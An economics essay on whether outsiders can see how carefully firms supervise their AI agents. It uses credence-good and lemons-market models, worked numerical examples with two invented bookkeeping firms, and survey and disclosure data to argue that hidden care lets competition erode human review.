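# Whether outsiders can see how carefully a firm uses AI agents, and which way competition then pushes

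## Careful use of AI agents and the people who might observe it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, changing files or making payments. Firms that use agents must decide how much the agents may do before a person checks the result. Checking makes errors rarer and smaller, but it takes time and adds to wages, and customers often cannot tell whether it was done. Since around 1970, economists have studied similar choices in markets such as car repair and medicine, where the seller knows more about quality than the buyer. Their work suggests that how carefully a firm behaves depends in part on who can see it.

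Two invented bookkeeping firms, Alder and Birch, use the same agent to pay their clients' bills and charge the same monthly fee. At Alder, a bookkeeper approves every payment that is large or goes to a new account. Birch saves the bookkeeper's wages by letting the agent send everything. In this example, a typical client has forty such large or new-account payments a month, the agent gets one in 2,000 of them badly wrong, and Alder's bookkeeper catches nine in ten of those mistakes. Over a year, about 98 percent of Alder's clients and 79 percent of Birch's would have no bad payments. Most of Birch's clients would therefore see the same results they probably would have seen at Alder, and on an ordinary day nobody outside the firms could tell the two services apart.

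Alder and Birch are user firms, which use AI agents in their own business, as distinct from developers, which build the models or agents. Care is what a user firm spends on keeping its agents' errors rare and small. It includes human checks, limits on permissions, testing, monitoring and ways to undo actions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list many of the same measures in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), including audits before and after launch, the "least privilege" rule (an agent gets access only to what its task requires) and designs that make actions reversible. They are sceptical of having a person approve every action. They argue that this gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer approves actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins the business. Alder's rule is cheaper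 because it covers only the most important payments, but a tired bookkeeper can approve those without checking them too.

How much checking looks reasonable also depends on what other firms do. The autonomy norm of a line of business is how much unchecked action by agents its firms treat as ordinary. If most bookkeeping firms came to let agents pay any bill under $10,000 without review, Alder's approvals would begin to look slow, and a manager there would need a reason to keep them. The norm can rise for good reasons. Agents that make fewer mistakes need less supervision, and a firm can drop a check that no longer catches anything without becoming careless. A rise is worrying when it happens because nobody outside the firms notices that they are checking less.

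### Search, experience and credence qualities

Whether Birch's clients can hold its choice against it depends on when, if ever, they find out. In 1970, the economist Phillip Nelson proposed sorting a product's qualities by when the buyer can judge them. Buyers can determine search qualities by inspection before the purchase, but they learn experience qualities only afterwards. In *Advertising as Information*, Nelson (1974) gave the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality. He argued that buyers control experience qualities mainly by deciding whether to buy the brand again.

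In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after use, or can judge only at great expense. A good or service with such qualities is called a credence good, and car repair is the usual example. As Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed everything the mechanic did.

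Economists have since used the term in two ways, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes. In the first, buyers do not know what they need but can observe how well off the purchase leaves them, as the car owner can. In the second, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it, as with organic food, low-emission electricity and tuna caught by dolphin-friendly boats. Care mostly fits the second usage. Alder's clients want a person to look at their large payments, and nothing about a payment shows whether anyone did. They are worse off than the car owner in one respect, because a year without a bad payment may be luck, whereas a car that runs is good evidence that the repair was sufficient.

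The classes describe individual qualities, so a single product, or a service that agents perform, can have qualities of every class. Tuna, for example, appears in both literatures, once for its taste and once for the way the boat caught it. The table classifies the parts of care from the standpoint of an ordinary client.

| Part of care | Class | How a client could judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Written terms: which actions need a person's approval, who pays for errors, how long the client has to cancel | Search | By reading the contract before signing |
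| Undoing errors that come to light: how fast the firm responds, whether it recovers the money | Experience | By living through an error |
| Human checks: whether a person looks, and how closely | Credence | Hardly ever, even after years of use |
| Permissions, testing and monitoring | Credence | Only by inspecting the firm's systems |

A buyer can read a written term before signing the contract, so the promise itself is a search quality. Whether the firm keeps the promise is usually a credence quality, which the buyer can't readily judge even after the purchase. The contract can look the same whether or not the firm does what it promised.

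The error rate is harder to classify. Clients can in principle learn it from experience, but only slowly. Suppose a client initially thinks a bookkeeping firm is equally likely to resemble Alder or Birch. With the numbers above, a clean year should raise the client's probability that the firm resembles Alder only from 50 to about 55 percent. A year with a bad payment would be far more informative and should cut that probability to about 10 percent, but most of Birch's clients never see a bad payment. Nelson's remedy, taking one's business elsewhere, is therefore rarely used, because most of the careless firm's customers are satisfied and have no particular reason not to be.

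Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways that sellers of credence goods can cheat: undertreatment (the customer gets less than the problem requires), overtreatment (the customer gets more than it requires) and overcharging (the seller bills for work it did not do). All three have counterparts in the use of agents. Birch may be undertreating its clients, though it has promised them no review. A firm that sold human review as an extra and then skipped it would be overcharging. A firm could also overtreat by selling layers of approval that its agents do not need, since a client who cannot observe the checks is unlikely to know how many are worth having.

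Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey with the folk advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part proves that a replacement took place, and an owner who knows enough to inspect it may also learn whether the replacement was necessary. With AI agents, the closest equivalent is a record of what the agent did and who approved it, but few outsiders are in a position to ask for one.

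### Buyers, business partners and the public

Visibility is the chance that an outsider learns how careful a firm is in time to act on it. Numerical examples use *v* for visibility, which ranges from 0 (the outsider never finds out) to 1 (the outsider always does). A firm's visibility depends on the outsider, because different outsiders see different things.

Buyers see the output and the contract. They can compare terms before signing, complain about errors they notice, demand a lower price or leave. A large corporate client may be able to bargain for more, but a small company that pays a monthly fee to Alder or Birch takes the standard terms and judges the service by its results.

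Business partners are the other firms whose systems or money are exposed to the user firm's agents, such as a bank that accepts Birch's payment instructions. They are often well placed to check how carefully the firm uses its agents. A partner can make access to logs a condition of doing business, reserve the right to audit, and run tests before it connects its systems, such as sending a duplicate invoice to see whether anyone stops it. Someone who knows how to read the logs can learn a good deal from them. For example, if a bookkeeper approves every payment two seconds after the agent proposes it, the bookkeeper is probably not reviewing the payments. A partner that dislikes what it finds can cap the sums involved, narrow the agent's access or refuse the connection.

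These powers come from negotiation, but some business relationships now form without it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that is assembling a contract review and delegates a summary of the indemnification clauses to another agent it found in a public registry. The second agent returns a clean, well-organised summary within seconds, which goes into the final document. The summary is wrong, but nothing in the exchange reveals the error. Public directories of agents are multiplying, and the agents in them differ widely in reliability in ways that nobody can observe from outside. A firm that connects to others this way is as exposed as a business partner but sees even less than an ordinary buyer, who at least has a contract to read.

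The public learns how carefully firms use AI agents from incidents, press reports and official records such as court filings and regulators' decisions. It usually learns late, and mostly about cases that went badly enough to make news. It can respond by buying elsewhere or pressing for new laws, and the response can be quick. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) noted that the app of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, climbed to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company stood up to the Pentagon. This is decent evidence that people will act on what they read about an AI company's principles. It is much weaker evidence that they reward care, because the public quarrel taught them nothing new about the company's internal checks.

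An agent's mistakes can also harm members of the public. When Birch's agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the supplier who goes unpaid never chose Birch and isn't a customer who could take its business elsewhere.

### The claim about competition

The claim is that competition pushes firms toward more or less care depending on whether outsiders can see care and attribute harm. Attribution means tracing a harm back to the firm and the practice that caused it. If Alder's clients can see that a person reviews their payments, and value it, Birch will lose clients until it hires its own bookkeeper. If they can't see it, Alder is paying wages for something no client notices, and someone at Alder will eventually question the expense. The first case is a race to the top, in which each firm's best response to its rivals is to take more care, and the second is a race to the bottom, in which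 its best response is to take less.

A market might have visibility without attribution, or the reverse. With visibility, a client can observe a firm's care in advance and avoid Birch before anything goes wrong. Attribution matters after a harm, when people can learn about a firm by tracing a bad payment to it.

Versions of this argument have circulated in AI policy for some years. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) start from the usual view in law and economics that market forces give companies reasons to make their products safe. But if consumers cannot find out how likely or costly safety failures are, they note, companies have an incentive to invest too little in preventing them. They add that failures can also harm people who never used the product. Better information for buyers would therefore not by itself protect Birch's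 unpaid supplier.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that races to the bottom in safety have been extremely common across industries because companies can push the costs of poor safety on to others. They argue that markets without regulation often fail in this way because consumers find it hard to assess product safety and workers find it hard to assess workplace safety. When a vehicle causes harm, tracing it to a product failure is relatively straightforward and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute which harms social media feeds have caused. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

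This account is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it, because transport and social media differ in more than how easily harms can be traced to their causes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that society has had over a century to develop transport safety standards, and that in the car's early decades people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Their list of historical races to the bottom also includes steamboats and early aviation, where it was easy to connect a wreck with the craft involved. Knowing what caused a harm seems not to have been enough until companies also had to bear its cost, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to regulation.

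They are more optimistic about AI than this history might suggest. They predict that market forces will be the main thing keeping people in control, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense." That seems right for errors that the firm itself pays for or that its clients notice quickly. It is less clearly right for Birch, whose agent is wrong once in 2,000 payments and whose clients are mostly content. Evidence against the general claim would be a market where firms cut care even though everyone can see it, or one where firms keep it up even though nobody can.

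Anthropic largely popularized the phrase "race to the top" in AI. The concern behind it appears in the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races and lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. Anthropic said there that it planned to make "externally legible commitments", meaning promises that outsiders could read and check. Later that year, its *Red teaming and model evaluations* described the free release of datasets from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) as an effort to stimulate a "race to the top" in AI safety. In a post on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) defined the term as the converse of a race to the bottom, meaning that companies have an incentive to improve their safeguards instead of weakening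 them.

According to the same post, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the policy's first version in September 2023. Meta took seventeen months. Anthropic also concedes that the safeguards it once envisaged for more capable models might prove impossible without collective action. Some companies also copied particular safeguards, such as filters for questions about biological weapons, but rivals most readily matched a published document, which anyone can read. This fits the claim about visibility fairly well, but it doesn't show whether the companies also kept pace with one another in the checks that outsiders couldn't see.

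## Why care in the use of agents is hard to see

If Birch's agent got one payment in ten wrong, its clients would notice within a month, without anyone having to inspect the firm. Birch would soon have to stop using an agent that bad. It is harder to compare firms whose agents almost always get things right.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Two firms could use agents for the same work, with the careless firm failing once in 1,000 tasks on average and the careful firm once in 10,000. A buyer who hires one of them without knowing which might see the first 1,000 tasks all go well. This would happen about 90 percent of the time with the careful firm and about 37 percent with the careless one. The successful run is therefore evidence that the buyer has hired the careful firm, but only by about 2.5 to 1.

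After *n* clean tasks, the evidence favors the careful firm by a factor of (0.9999 ÷ 0.999)ⁿ. This factor reaches 20 after about 3,300 clean tasks. If both failure rates were ten times lower, reaching 20 would take about 33,000. As agents improve, clients suffer fewer failures, but a careful firm takes longer to show that it is careful. The table gives the wait for a client with 480 important payments a year, as at Alder and Birch.

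| Failure rates of the two firms | Clean tasks needed for 20 to 1 | Years at 480 tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 3,300 | 7 |
| 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000 (Birch and Alder) | 6,700 | 14 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 69 |

Even a record that favors carefulness by 20 to 1 may not settle whether a firm is careful. A buyer who initially thought the two kinds of firm equally likely would now be about 95 percent sure of having a careful one. If only one firm in ten is careful, the same record makes the buyer just 69 percent sure. A careful firm also has a 28 percent chance of failing at least once in the number of tasks it takes to reach 20 to 1. Any one failure is ten times as likely to come from a careless firm as from a careful one. In the first row of the table, that cancels out the evidence from about 2,600 clean tasks, so a careful firm with one early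 failure can look careless for years.

If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A thousand clean tasks are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 1 in 333. A clean year at Birch is consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 160, more than twelve times the true rate.

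Both calculations assume that every task carries the same risk, that failures are independent and that the client notices each one. These assumptions are often false in real work. If clients notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Failures can also cluster, since one faulty instruction may spoil every payment of a certain type until someone corrects it, and a client with no bills of that type learns nothing about the fault. Firms also take on different work, so a careful firm that accepts messy accounts may fail more often than a careless rival with easy ones.

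### Who sees enough tasks

Anyone who can observe many clients at once has a better chance of telling the firms apart. Suppose a bank handles payments for 200 clients of each firm, and each group makes 8,000 important payments a month. The bank could expect about four bad payments a month from Birch and one every two or three months from Alder. It could tell the firms apart fairly soon if someone reported the bad payments to it. An insurer that covers many bookkeeping firms can similarly pool their claims, and a regulator can order firms to hand over their figures.

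A partner with enough access doesn't have to wait for failures. With the clients' permission, the bank could plant two bad invoices that it knows the agent will accept. Alder's bookkeeper, who catches nine in ten such errors, would stop at least one of them 99 percent of the time. Birch, which has no human review, would stop neither. Both invoices would therefore be 100 times as likely to go through at Birch as at Alder. Ten years of clean payments, by comparison, would be only about nine times as likely at Alder as at Birch. A small client could try the same test on its own bills, but it would need to know which errors fool the agent, and few clients would think of it.

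Large organizations are also more likely to ask questions. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from Britain's science and technology ministry, found that 48 percent of large businesses reviewed the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 12 percent of micro businesses, the smallest class. Cyber security is only part of using agents carefully, but a business that never asks a supplier about it probably doesn't investigate how carefully the supplier uses agents. The survey also suggests that a pooled count could miss many incidents, since only 40 percent of the businesses that identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one outside the organization.

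Regulators can compel firms to answer questions, but they do not always ask the most useful ones. The Bank of England said in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that it would run the fourth edition of its joint survey of AI adoption with the Financial Conduct Authority in 2026. A survey of adoption can show where firms use AI without showing how often their agents fail. Many regulators are also new to the technology. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* covered 130 regulators, and Retail Banker International reported that 48 percent of them were still exploring adopting AI or had not engaged with it at all. A regulator can count failures without using AI itself, but it may struggle to interpret an agent's logs.

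### What a finished task leaves out

Some errors surface long after the work is done. Suppose Birch's agent puts an expense in the wrong tax category. The accounts balance, and the client is satisfied until a tax inspector asks about the expense two years later. If every error took six months to surface, a clean first year would be evidence only about the first six months' work. Excessive permissions can stay harmless for even longer, because they do no damage until an attack or a mistake involves them. The Cambridge researcher Leon Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that without proper disclosure "vulnerabilities may only come to light when they are exploited."

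Delay also makes errors harder to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that the company's customers had built on its Claude models. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible, as when an agent sends an email to a customer. That is encouraging, but a reversible mistake still stays in place until someone notices it.

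A correct result also doesn't show whether anyone checked it. Anthropic had far more information than any client, since it could have Claude classify each action using the instructions and conversation history, but it still could not be sure whether a person was involved. About 73 percent of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But it also warns that an agent that seems to act alone may have its work reviewed by a person later, where Anthropic cannot see it, so the errors could run in either direction.

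Even when a person approves the agent's actions, the approval may be a formality. Compare the Cloud's *AI Governance and Enterprise Risk* (2026) warns that this can happen if a firm lacks trained staff and clear accountability. A client who asks Alder whether a person approves large payments will hear "yes" whether or not that person reviews them carefully.

Counting approvals would not solve the problem, because people who approve fewer actions may be supervising in another way. Anthropic found such a pattern among users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Newer users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by their 750th session, that share had passed 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Anthropic concludes that they had shifted from approving each step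 to watching and stepping in. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its evidence comes mostly from software engineering, where people can test the output. Still, scoring users by approvals alone would rank an attentive expert below a beginner who approves everything.

### Several firms behind one agent

Birch's agent is probably the work of several companies. A developer trains the underlying model, an agent builder adds tools and instructions, and Birch decides what the agent may do. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 interviews with teams that run agents, found that teams make agents reliable through the design of the whole system rather than better algorithms. Much of the care therefore goes into parts that the model's developer does not control or see.

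Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze, for example, to assemble agents from templates. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues) reports that Breeze requires human approval by default, but that agents that start automatically when data changes can run without it. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of its product, and its customers cannot inspect how the underlying OpenAI model behaves. Alder and Birch could run Breeze with different settings, and a client could not learn from anything HubSpot publishes which firm had kept the approvals.

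Contracts could close some of these gaps. In late 2025, Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2026), examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees. It found limited evidence of contract terms specifically covering audit rights, model updates or incident reporting. AI also came embedded in other software, which made it hard for the institutions to assess the underlying models. If a large bank has trouble finding out what its supplier changed, the bank's customers are unlikely to find out.

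The same division of labor makes mistakes hard to trace. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six presented themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. A supplier who receives a mistaken order may not know that an agent sent it. A supplier who does know would still have to work out whether the fault lay in the model, the builder's tools or the user firm's settings.

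### The AI Agent Index

The Index tried to record what the public can find out about such products. The researchers selected 30 prominent agents from 95 candidates. All 30 were publicly available, suited to general work and usable with little set-up. Twelve were chat applications, five worked through a browser or directly on a device, and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks. Seven experts filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price and emergency stop. They relied on public information and did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but they gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. The entries describe the agents as of December 31, 2025, and the AI Agent Index website still listed this edition as current in June 2026.

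The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or about one in six. They found none for 135 of the 240 entries on safety and evaluation, more than half. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. Developers were more willing to discuss what their products could do. Nine agents had capability benchmark scores, often without comparable evidence about safety.

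More autonomous agents did not reliably come with more disclosure. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page lists 13 agents at "frontier levels of autonomy". Safety evaluations of the agent itself had been published for only 4 of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. An evaluation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one.

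Outsiders learn least from developers about business platforms, with 66 percent of their safety entries blank, compared with 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat applications. This is awkward for the clients of firms like Birch, because the user firm's own care matters most with these platforms. They often leave customers to set up safeguards, and the finished agents can run with nobody involved.

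The Index measures what developers disclose, not how safe their agents are or how carefully firms supervise them. A blank entry means that the researchers found nothing, but the developer may have tested thoroughly without publishing the results. A developer with a full set of entries may still have a mediocre safety program. The Index also leaves out agents built for a single trade, such as bookkeeping. It does show that a buyer who wants to study an agent before hiring a firm that uses it will often find little published information.

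### What firms know about their own agents

A client who formed an accurate picture of Birch could not rely on it for long. If the agent's builder changed the model every three months, a typical client would see about 120 important payments under each version. Even if none of them went wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 40, by the rule of three. Payments made under earlier versions are also some evidence, because Birch's habits may outlast an update, but the client cannot tell how much weight to give them.

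Practice can also change without an update. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests to Anthropic that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work. A firm could loosen its supervision just as gradually, without deciding to.

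Firms often have trouble monitoring their own agents. APRA found that the institutions it examined relied on samples and one-off reviews, although the systems could change or degrade later. Few had continuous checks that would reveal a failing control in good time, and many internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess agents. These are large, closely supervised institutions, so small bookkeeping firms are unlikely to do much better. APRA's letter does not name the institutions, so customers cannot use it to choose among them.

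Some firms do not have a full list of the agents operating inside them. Staff can set up agents without permission, which is known as shadow AI. APRA saw firms respond mainly with written policies and after-the-fact detection instead of technical barriers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reviews tools a firm might use to find such agents, including network monitors and inventories of the software on employees' computers. Its catalog of online services to watch for includes 50 model providers, 29 platforms that run models for others and 25 aggregators that offer access to many models. A firm that watched only for the best-known names would miss much of this traffic, and a network monitor cannot detect requests to a model that runs entirely on someone's laptop.

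Surveys suggest the same, although their questions differ. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026) reports the answers of more than 3,400 people who work in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. Of these, 36 percent said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, and 20 percent did not know how humans oversee AI decisions at their organization. Fifty-six percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 43 percent were fairly or completely confident that their organization could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators. ISACA is a professional association whose members work in this field, and someone else at the organization may know what a respondent does not, but the respondents are the people a manager would normally ask.

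The DSIT survey has a broader sample and a narrower question. About 31 percent of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24 percent of that group had practices for managing the cyber security risks. The group includes businesses that were not yet using AI, so the share among actual users could be higher.

Figures from consultancies, which sell advice on the subject, vary more. Deloitte found that about 80 percent of the organizations it surveyed lacked mature governance of agents, such as clear limits on their decisions and real-time monitoring. KPMG (2026) found that 66 percent of organizations had monitoring dashboards and 61 percent had approval processes. Both findings could be right, since a firm can have a dashboard without having decided what its agents may do or who should respond to an alert.

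A firm that lacks this knowledge cannot give its clients an accurate account of its care, even if it wants to. A legal duty to report may not be enough either. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) found that the Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses only in March 2026, although the reporting requirements had been in development since 2020. Officials there could not determine why the agency had not published one earlier, citing a lack of documentation and turnover among the staff responsible.

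## How hidden care pushes competition downward

Clients who cannot tell Alder from Birch may still know that some bookkeeping firms check their agents' work and others don't. The price they will pay then depends on how common they think careful firms are, and it is the same for careful and careless firms. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) showed how this can drive good sellers out of the market.

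### Akerlof's market for lemons

Akerlof's main example is the used car. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or bad (a "lemon"), but a buyer can't tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price is too low for many owners of good cars, so they keep their cars. The average car on sale gets worse, so buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars withdraw.

The same could happen to work that firms do with agents. Suppose a job is worth 100 to the buyer if the firm checks its agent's work and 45 if it does not. The job costs the firm 60 with checks and 40 without. Checking is the better use of money because the job then creates 40 in value beyond its cost, rather than 5.

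If half the firms are careful and buyers pay what they expect a job to be worth, the price is 72.50. A careful firm earns 12.50 a job and a careless one earns 32.50. More generally, if a share *q* of firms is careful, the price is 45 + 55*q*. It falls below 60, the cost of careful work, when *q* is less than 15 ÷ 55, or about 27 percent. Careful firms then lose money on every job and leave. The price drops to 45, and the careless firms that remain earn 5 a job.

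Akerlof showed that a market can even disappear. In his extreme case, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price *p*, owners offer only the cars that are worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth only three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price, even though every car would be worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

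Agent work would probably not disappear in this way, because in many uses even careless work is worth more than it costs. A market that had lost all its careful firms might look healthy, with plenty of sellers and low prices, but nobody would sell careful work any more, a loss of 35 a job in the example. Akerlof makes the same point about dishonesty, which causes losses by driving away honest business as well as by cheating buyers.

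### When firms can drop their checks

This example treats each firm as careful or careless by nature. It illustrates adverse selection, in which worse sellers drive out better ones because buyers cannot tell them apart. But a firm that uses agents can quickly change their settings, so it also faces moral hazard, the temptation to lower quality when buyers cannot see it do so. Akerlof wrote about adverse selection, and he notes in a footnote that the economist Kenneth Arrow's earlier work on medical care emphasized moral hazard instead.

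Moral hazard is a worse problem than adverse selection in this example. Under adverse selection, careful firms can survive as long as they make up more than 27 percent of the market. Under moral hazard, firms choose whether to be careful, and they all drop their checks even if every firm starts out careful. At the start, the price is 100 and each firm earns 40 a job. A small firm that drops its checks still gets about 100, because it barely affects the average, and it now earns about 60. Dropping the checks saves 20 a job however many other firms are careful, so every firm does it. The price then falls to 45 and each firm earns 5 a job, instead of the 40 it would have earned if they had all kept their checks.

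Akerlof traces the problem to buyers judging sellers by a group average, so that the returns to good quality "accrue mainly to the entire group". This suggests an exception for very large firms, which make up much of the group themselves. If a firm does a share *s* of all the jobs, dropping its checks lowers the price by 55*s*. When *s* is above about 36 percent, this loss is larger than the 20 the firm saves. Firms of equal size would therefore keep their checks if there were two of them, but not if there were three. The exception holds only if buyers can accurately estimate how much of the market's work is careless, which is hard to do when failures are rare.

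The race to the bottom can happen even if buyers suspect nothing. If Birch's clients wrongly assume that a person reviews their payments, Birch still saves the bookkeeper's wages while charging the same fee. The clients then bear the loss instead of the firms, and nobody can tell from the price that quality has dropped.

Buyers need different information for each of the two problems. If firms never changed, buyers would need to check each firm's care only once. Under moral hazard, a firm can pass an inspection in March and stop checking its agents' work in April, so buyers need up-to-date information.

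### How much visibility care needs

Suppose a buyer has some chance, *v*, of learning before paying whether the firm checks its agent's work. A buyer who finds out pays 100 for careful work and 45 for careless work. A buyer who doesn't pays the same price to either kind of firm. Being careful therefore raises a firm's expected revenue by 55*v* and costs 20, so it is profitable when *v* is above about 0.36.

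The general condition is

*v* > *c* ÷ *Δ*

where *c* is the extra cost of care and *Δ* is the buyer's premium, meaning how much more the buyer would pay for work known to be careful. The price that uninformed buyers pay does not appear in the condition, because a firm gets it either way. The threshold is therefore the same whether careful firms are common or rare.

A modest improvement in visibility may accomplish nothing. Raising *v* from 0.05 to 0.30 increases what checks bring in from 2.75 to 16.50 a job, which is still less than they cost. At 0.40 they bring in 22, and every firm has a reason to adopt them. Real firms have different costs, so they would not all switch at once. Even so, a disclosure rule that seems to have failed may have improved visibility, but not enough to change what firms do.

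Visibility also varies among a firm's clients. Suppose 40 percent of Alder's jobs come from large companies that always inspect its procedures, and the rest come from small clients that never do. If Alder treats all clients alike, its average visibility is 0.4, which is enough to make checks profitable, and the small clients benefit from the large companies' inspections. But software makes it easy to use different settings for each client. A firm that can tell who inspects would earn more by checking only those clients' payments, and the small clients would lose their protection.

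Care is worth having whenever *Δ* is greater than *c*, but a firm profits from it only when *v* times *Δ* is greater than *c*. When *c* is between *v* times *Δ* and *Δ*, buyers would pay for care if they could see it, but firms that provide it are at a competitive disadvantage. The calculation covers a single job, so it leaves out the value of repeat business. It also counts only what the buyer would pay, so it excludes harm to other people, such as Birch's unpaid supplier.

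The condition assumes that sellers capture the whole premium, but buyers keep part of it when firms undercut one another. If a careful firm could charge only 27.50 more than a careless one, instead of 55, the threshold would double to about 0.73. If it could charge less than 20 more, the higher price alone would not cover the cost of care, however visible that care was.

A careful firm can also gain by winning more clients. If every buyer could see care, buyers would be 40 better off with a careful firm charging 60 but only 5 better off with a careless firm charging 40, so the careful firm would get all the business. Undercutting therefore does the most damage when only some buyers can see care and the others choose the lowest price.

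### A low-quality trap

Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) model this situation in *AI as a Credence Good* with two competing AI providers. Each provider first chooses high or low quality. A provider that chooses high quality then decides how much to spend on certification, and finally both set their prices. High quality requires an upfront investment, costs more per use and makes the service slower. Certification is always truthful, but only some users understand it. The others judge by price and speed, although they would also benefit from the reliable service if they chose it.

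To illustrate the trap, suppose that careful work is worth 55 more and costs 20 more per job, as in the earlier example, and that half of the clients can recognize it without further spending on certification. The example leaves out the difference in speed for simplicity. There are 1,000 jobs, and clients have their own reasons to prefer one firm, such as software that already works with it. Each firm's most loyal clients would stay until its price was 30 higher than its rival's.

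If both firms are careless, they split the jobs and each earns a margin of 30 per job, for a profit of 15,000. If one becomes careful, clients see an average advantage of 27.50, because only half of them recognize the full 55. That is 7.50 more than the extra cost per job, but price competition lets the firm add only 2.50 to its margin. It also attracts a few more clients, bringing its total to about 542 jobs. Before the cost of building testing and monitoring systems, its profit rises by about 2,600, while firms and clients together gain about 18,900. If the systems cost 10,000, neither firm builds them, although they would be worth almost twice their cost.

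Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. They distinguish it from an ordinary lemons market because firms choose their quality, so the problem is the incentive to invest. With these numbers, if fewer than about 36 percent of clients could recognize careful work, a firm would not gain from it even if the investment were free. This is the earlier threshold with *v* replaced by the share of clients who can recognize careful work.

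The result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, clients who do not understand certification ignore it completely, whereas real clients might trust a certificate they could not interpret, or hire someone who could. Firms in the model also compete only once, so they have no reputations to protect. The model has not yet been tested against data, and it concerns companies that provide AI, so applying it to firms like Alder and Birch is an extension. Still, it shows how competition can stop firms from building something clients would value, even when nobody lies.

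Under some conditions, the model has two stable outcomes. If both firms are careful, neither wants to cut quality, and if both are careless, neither wants to be the first to improve. Firms in one line of business could therefore stay careful while firms in another, with the same agents and the same costs, stay careless.

### From visibility to autonomy norms

In bookkeeping, an autonomy norm might be a limit below which agents pay bills without review. Suppose reviewing a payment takes three minutes and costs $2. As before, the agent gets one payment in 2,000 badly wrong, and the reviewer catches nine in ten of those mistakes. If a mistake loses the whole payment, a review prevents an expected loss of 0.045 percent of the amount, so it is worth $2 only for payments above about $4,400.

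A firm that maximizes its own profit will set a higher limit because it receives only a fraction *v* of the review's value. The table assumes that clients who can see the reviews would pay exactly what the reviews are worth to them.

| Visibility (*v*) | Payments a firm would review |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above $4,400 |
| 0.5 | Above $8,900 |
| 0.1 | Above $44,000 |

Where outsiders can see little of how carefully firms use AI agents, firms could come to see it as normal for an agent to make a $40,000 payment without review. This could happen without anyone deciding to be reckless. Each firm would drop the reviews that lose it money, and managers would then compare their own limits with those of other firms that had done the same.

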